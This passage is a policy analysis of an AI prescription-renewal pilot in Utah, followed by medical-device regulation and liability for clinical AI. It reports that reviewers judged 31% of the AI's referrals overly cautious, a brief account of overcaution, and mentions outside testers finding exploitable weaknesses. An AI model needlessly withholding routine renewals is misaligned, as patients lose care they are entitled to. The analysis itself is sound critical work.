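Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers called 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

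The 97% figure overstates the system's performance. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. Even on these figures, in about 2% of all requests the AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved it. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether to require access to the patient's existing health record.

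About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, so the results can't show how safe the system would be on its own.

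The planned phases would not settle the question either. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases came through without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 420. The monthly sample would also be slow to detect serious errors. If there were 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 had a serious error, reviewers checking 10% of them would have about a 10% chance of seeing an error in any month and a 70% chance over a year. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample too, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

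The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each renewal requires clinical judgement, and that patients who go without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every case and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This reply answers the objection only for the first phase, when physicians review every case. The state later removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

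### Device rules, and skills that may escape them

In the United States, most surgical robots reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots they studied went through it, and that only 19 had clinical test data. They warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes adds up to a very different machine. New kinds of moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest review, which might apply to future robots at levels 4 and 5.

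Retraining can change a policy after the FDA has reviewed it. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, describe the FDA's solution, a predetermined change control plan. The developer sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will retrain and update the system. It can then make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan might cover retraining a clipping policy on demonstrations from more hospitals, but would probably not cover teaching it to remove an appendix.

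The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU medical device law applies in the meantime. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, a restriction that could apply once a system acts alone.

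The United Kingdom regulates medical AI mainly through its existing medical device law. Its regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test AI medical devices under supervision. In 2025, the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

Much of this law is written for companies that make products and sell them to hospitals, so it doesn't fit a pharmacist who records a skill file for her own clinic. The AI company sells a general office tool with no stated medical purpose, and the clinic sells nothing, so perhaps nobody applies to a regulator. US rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make solely for their own practice. EU law lets a hospital make and use its own device without the usual certification if, among other conditions, it doesn't transfer the device to another organisation and no equivalent product on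 the market meets its patients' needs. British law may also exclude much of what a hospital makes for its own patients.

These exemptions make more sense for a custom-made splint than for a file that a colleague can email to 50 clinics. Once the file leaves the hospital, the exemption may no longer apply, and recipients may not realise this. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a warning about an "oversight gap" for AI tools outside the FDA's authority, and recommend that each hospital set up a committee to vet AI systems and audit them regularly. If a home-made skill file can change a prescription, the committee should treat it like a purchased system.

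### Who is liable when the system is wrong

| Party | Possible grounds for liability | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defective design, poor testing, or failure to warn of known limits | The hospital used the system outside its stated purpose |
| Hospital | Poor vetting, no monitoring, missed updates, or leaving a failing system in use | It followed the developer's instructions and checked performance |
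| Supervising clinician | Following advice that a competent colleague would have rejected | She had no realistic chance to notice or intervene |
| Expert who gave the demonstration | Knowingly or carelessly misleading the developer | She never treated the patient or decided to release the system |

Few court decisions address liability when a system performs or assists with a clinical task. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the surgeon to remain responsible for meeting the standard of care, and note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or software. Holding the surgeon responsible is reasonable when a system drafts or advises, but harder to justify when a robot acts faster than the surgeon can respond, because the hospital and the developer chose that arrangement. Contracts may also shift the cost, since developers can disclaim liability or require a hospital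 to cover their losses. Congdon calls liability for the failure of autonomous surgical systems unresolved.

A new EU product liability directive counts software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the developer for a defect without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Utah's agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic and requires the company to protect the state offices involved from claims. But the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors that injure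 patients. Nolla's prescriptions each carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them, so a patient may hold that clinician responsible for a decision the clinician never saw.

Hashimoto and colleagues discuss developers, hospitals and surgeons, but not the expert whose demonstration the system was trained on. A claim against her would usually be weak, because she has no treatment relationship with the patient the system is later used on, and the developer chose her recording, trained on it and decided the result was good enough. A surgeon whose employer reused footage of her ordinary operations has an even stronger defence, because she never offered that work as a model. The footage could still be evidence of how she treated the patient in it.

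An expert shouldn't be liable for an honest omission. Experts commonly forget to mention steps, as the pharmacist might with her antibiotic check, and a developer who knows this should test for such gaps. The pharmacist could be liable, however, if she hid a known danger, invented a demonstration or assured the developer that the rule was safe for every patient.

In the warfarin clinic, the pharmacist who recorded the task might also approve the skill file, own it and supervise the agent. A patient could then blame her for approving an unsafe file or ignoring a warning, even if her demonstration was sound. Before she records anything, she should have a written agreement that separates these roles, commits the developer or hospital to testing the system, and covers her legal costs for honest mistakes. It should also give her a way to report an error she notices later, and oblige whoever runs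 the system to act on her report.
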